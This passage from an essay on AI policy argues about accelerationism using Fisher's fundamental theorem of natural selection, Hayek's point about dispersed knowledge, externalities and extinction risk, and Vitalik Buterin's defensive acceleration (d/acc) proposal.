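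According to the 1930 theorem, mean fitness rises at a rate equal to the additive genetic variance in fitness. Fitness here means success in leaving descendants. Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and the additive part comes from each gene's average effect, excluding effects that depend on particular combinations of genes.

If 50 of 100 bacteria leave three descendants each and the other 50 leave one each, mean fitness is 2 and the variance is 1. The next generation has 150 of the fast type and 50 of the slow type, so its mean fitness is 2.5. *Cumulants, Moments and Selection* (2025) gives the rule that, with separate generations like these, mean fitness rises by the variance divided by the mean, here 1/2. Selection also uses up the variation it depends on, so the variance falls to 0.75 and the next rise is only 0.3.

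Variety isn't worth having for its own sake, either. If each of the 100 bacteria left three descendants, the variance would be zero and mean fitness couldn't rise, but it would already be at the level the mixed population is moving toward. Adding 50 bacteria that leave fewer descendants would restore the variance but lower mean fitness.

The theorem is also weaker than the founders need. In *The Fundamental Theorem of Natural Selection*, Baez (2021) splits the change in mean fitness into two parts. The first comes from fitter types becoming more common and always equals the variance in fitness. The second comes from changes in how fit each type is, and is zero only in special cases, such as when every type's fitness stays constant. If the second part is negative and larger in size than the first, mean fitness falls. Baez concludes that variance causes change, but not necessarily progress.

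Alexander's example of a thousand fish farmers shows how this can happen. When half of them have switched off their filters, the farmers without filters make $500 a month and the others make $200, an average of $350. If farmers copy whoever earns more, they all eventually switch off their filters and the average falls to zero, even though profits differ between farmers until the last filter goes off.

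*Wright's adaptive landscape versus Fisher's fundamental theorem* (Frank, 2011) explains that Fisher meant his theorem to isolate the effect of natural selection, and never claimed to predict how real populations change. Fisher thought that better competitors usually cancel most of the gain in fitness, since a population whose fitness kept rising would overrun the world.

Technology policy is even further from the theorem's assumptions. Companies copy rivals, hire their staff and change their minds, rather than inheriting fixed traits and breeding. Whatever makes money spreads, whether or not it is good for growth in the long run. Selection also works only if failures leave survivors. When a badly designed phone bankrupts its maker, everybody else can learn from it, but nobody would be left to learn from an experiment that destroyed civilisation. If 100 laboratories each ran an independent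 0.1 per cent risk of destroying it, the chance that at least one would do so is about 9.5 per cent. For someone whose main concern is permanent failure, that is a reason to want less variety in the few technologies that could cause it.

### Dispersed knowledge

Friedrich Hayek gave a better argument against central control, without relying on biology, in his 1945 essay *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. The facts that planners would need exist only as incomplete and often contradictory bits of knowledge scattered among separate people. Prices let people act on facts they don't know. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin goes up, and manufacturers on the other side of the world use less of it without hearing about the mine.

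This is a good reason for governments not to decide which AI products people need. A hospital manager knows better than any ministry where her nurses lose time. The *Notes* add that even with total surveillance, planners would still rely on crude models. The founders also suggest a group of "network states" that would have different systems of government and compete for members and money.

But prices reflect a cost only when the buyer or seller has to pay it. A factory that poisons a river can sell cheaply because it doesn't pay for the harm to people downstream. Extinction is the extreme case, since no insurers or claimants would survive. Moving to a different network state wouldn't protect people from a worldwide plague.

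A prohibition also takes much less knowledge than a plan. Governments could ban leaded petrol without knowing where anyone was driving. Amodei's proposals are partly meant to give regulators knowledge they lack. WPXI reports that he wants mandatory testing by government agencies or licensed outside bodies, as well as independent evaluators inside AI companies with access similar to an employee's. Hayek's argument also counts against AI companies if a few executives are to decide for everyone.

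### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tried to keep the case for variety while taking the danger seriously. In his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*, he agreed with accelerationists that delaying technology usually does great harm, but argued that AI is different enough to deserve unusual care. He called his alternative d/acc, and Unchained quotes him as saying that the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He complained that too many plans on both sides meant "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power".

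The idea is to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them. Cleaner indoor air, for example, makes every airborne disease harder to spread, whether it came from a bat or a laboratory. A summit in November 2024 covered biological defence, secure software, physical resilience and better ways for the public to work out what is true, and closed with a panel of Buterin, Hanson and Dourado (*d/acc closing panel*, 2024). Much of this can go ahead without a central plan. 80,000 Hours describes a scheme that covers founders' living expenses for 12 weeks while they look for a business idea in defensive technology, in exchange for an option to invest $250,000.

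Defence makes variety safer, because if one laboratory's mistake can't kill everybody, the others can learn from it and carry on experimenting. This answers the main objection to the founders' use of Fisher and deals with the source of danger that matters most in Bostrom's calculation. A growth-only accelerationist therefore has good reason to prefer speeding up defence to speeding up everything at once.

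Deciding which technologies are defensive is harder. A program that finds flaws in software helps both the people who repair them and the people who use them to break in. Somebody has to judge which use will outweigh the other, and Hayek's doubts apply to that judgement as well. There may also be no good defence against a hostile superintelligence. Buterin seems to take that possibility seriously. In *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he considered giving the world a way to cut its available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two if legal liability for harm from AI proved too weak.

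Buterin and the growth-only accelerationist would also defend different things. Buterin wants clean air because people breathe it, but once machines could look after themselves, the growth-only accelerationist would rather spend the money on protecting the servers.
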